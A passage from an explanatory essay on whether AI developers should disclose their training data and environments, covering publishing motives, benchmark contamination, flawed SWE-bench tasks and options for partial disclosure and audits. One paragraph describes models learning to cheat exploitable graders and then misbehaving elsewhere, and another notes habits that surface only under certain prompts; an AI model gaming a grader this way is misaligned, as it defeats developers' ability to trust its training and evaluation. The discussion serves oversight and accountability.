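Prime Intellect hopes to make its Environments Hub the main place to find environments, and it needs to offer free ones to attract users. Ai2 is a nonprofit whose purpose is open research. Publishing brings DeepSeek scientific credit, as when *Nature* accepted its paper on R1, and probably helps it recruit researchers who want their work to be known. Companies seldom explain how much each motive matters to them, so this account is partly inferred from how they make money.

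Publishing training data can also improve a developer's product, as when outsiders found test questions in Olmo 3's training data. A laboratory that keeps its data secret has to find such errors with its own staff.

A laboratory in second or third place loses less by publishing than the leader would, because it has less of a lead to give away. It also gains if other groups adopt its tools and improve them. This may explain why the companies with the strongest models say the least about their data, and why a company might stop publishing if it took the lead.

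### What secrecy costs everyone else

When developers keep their work private, other researchers have to repeat it, as the SynLogic team did with its puzzle generators. Failed experiments are even less likely to appear in a paper, so several laboratories may each run the same experiment to learn that a filter is useless.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can examine the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they are public. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and that a check of 138 tasks found substantial problems in 59.4% of them. Outsiders can't check a laboratory's private training tasks, though there is reason to expect faults there too. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many companies carelessly use AI to build copies of websites, and that the results are buggy and useless.

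A buggy environment wastes computing power, but one with an exploitable grader is more dangerous because a model that learns to cheat in it can then behave badly in other settings. People who test only the finished model may see the bad behavior but be unable to trace it to the task that caused it. They also can't warn other laboratories that bought the same environment.

### How much companies should disclose

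Full disclosure would let outsiders examine the graders, check the data for test questions and repeat the training. The short lags strengthen the case for it, because a company loses less by publishing if its rivals will catch up within months anyway. But a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on expert-made tasks and had to give them to competitors would probably buy fewer next time. Some material also shouldn't be public, such as the employee records in Spirit's archive or tasks that teach a model to attack software. These objections are much weaker for data that a company generated cheaply from public problems.

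Supporters of secrecy can argue that the finished model's behavior is what matters. A laboratory could let independent researchers test the model thoroughly without revealing how it made the training data. It would keep its reason to invest, and fewer people would have access to material that hackers want. But tests of behavior can miss a habit that appears only under certain prompts, and a high benchmark score means little if nobody can check whether the model trained on the questions. Most developers in California and the EU also can no longer lawfully say nothing about their training data, though the summaries they must publish would not show whether a model has such a habit or trained on benchmark questions.

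Partial disclosure is meant to give reviewers the information they need without giving rivals the tasks. A company could name its teacher models, publish its graders' error rates, and report the results of its search for test questions in its training data. Little of this would help a competitor build a dataset. Independent auditors could inspect the environments in confidence. The company could also publish tasks after a year or two, when they have lost much of their competitive value, although Kourabi and Patel note that laboratories reuse some environments for later models.

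Even with an audit, other groups couldn't repeat the training, and the public would have to trust auditors whose evidence it can't see. A company that picks a hundred environments to show an auditor will pick good ones, so the auditor would need access to the full list and the right to draw a random sample.
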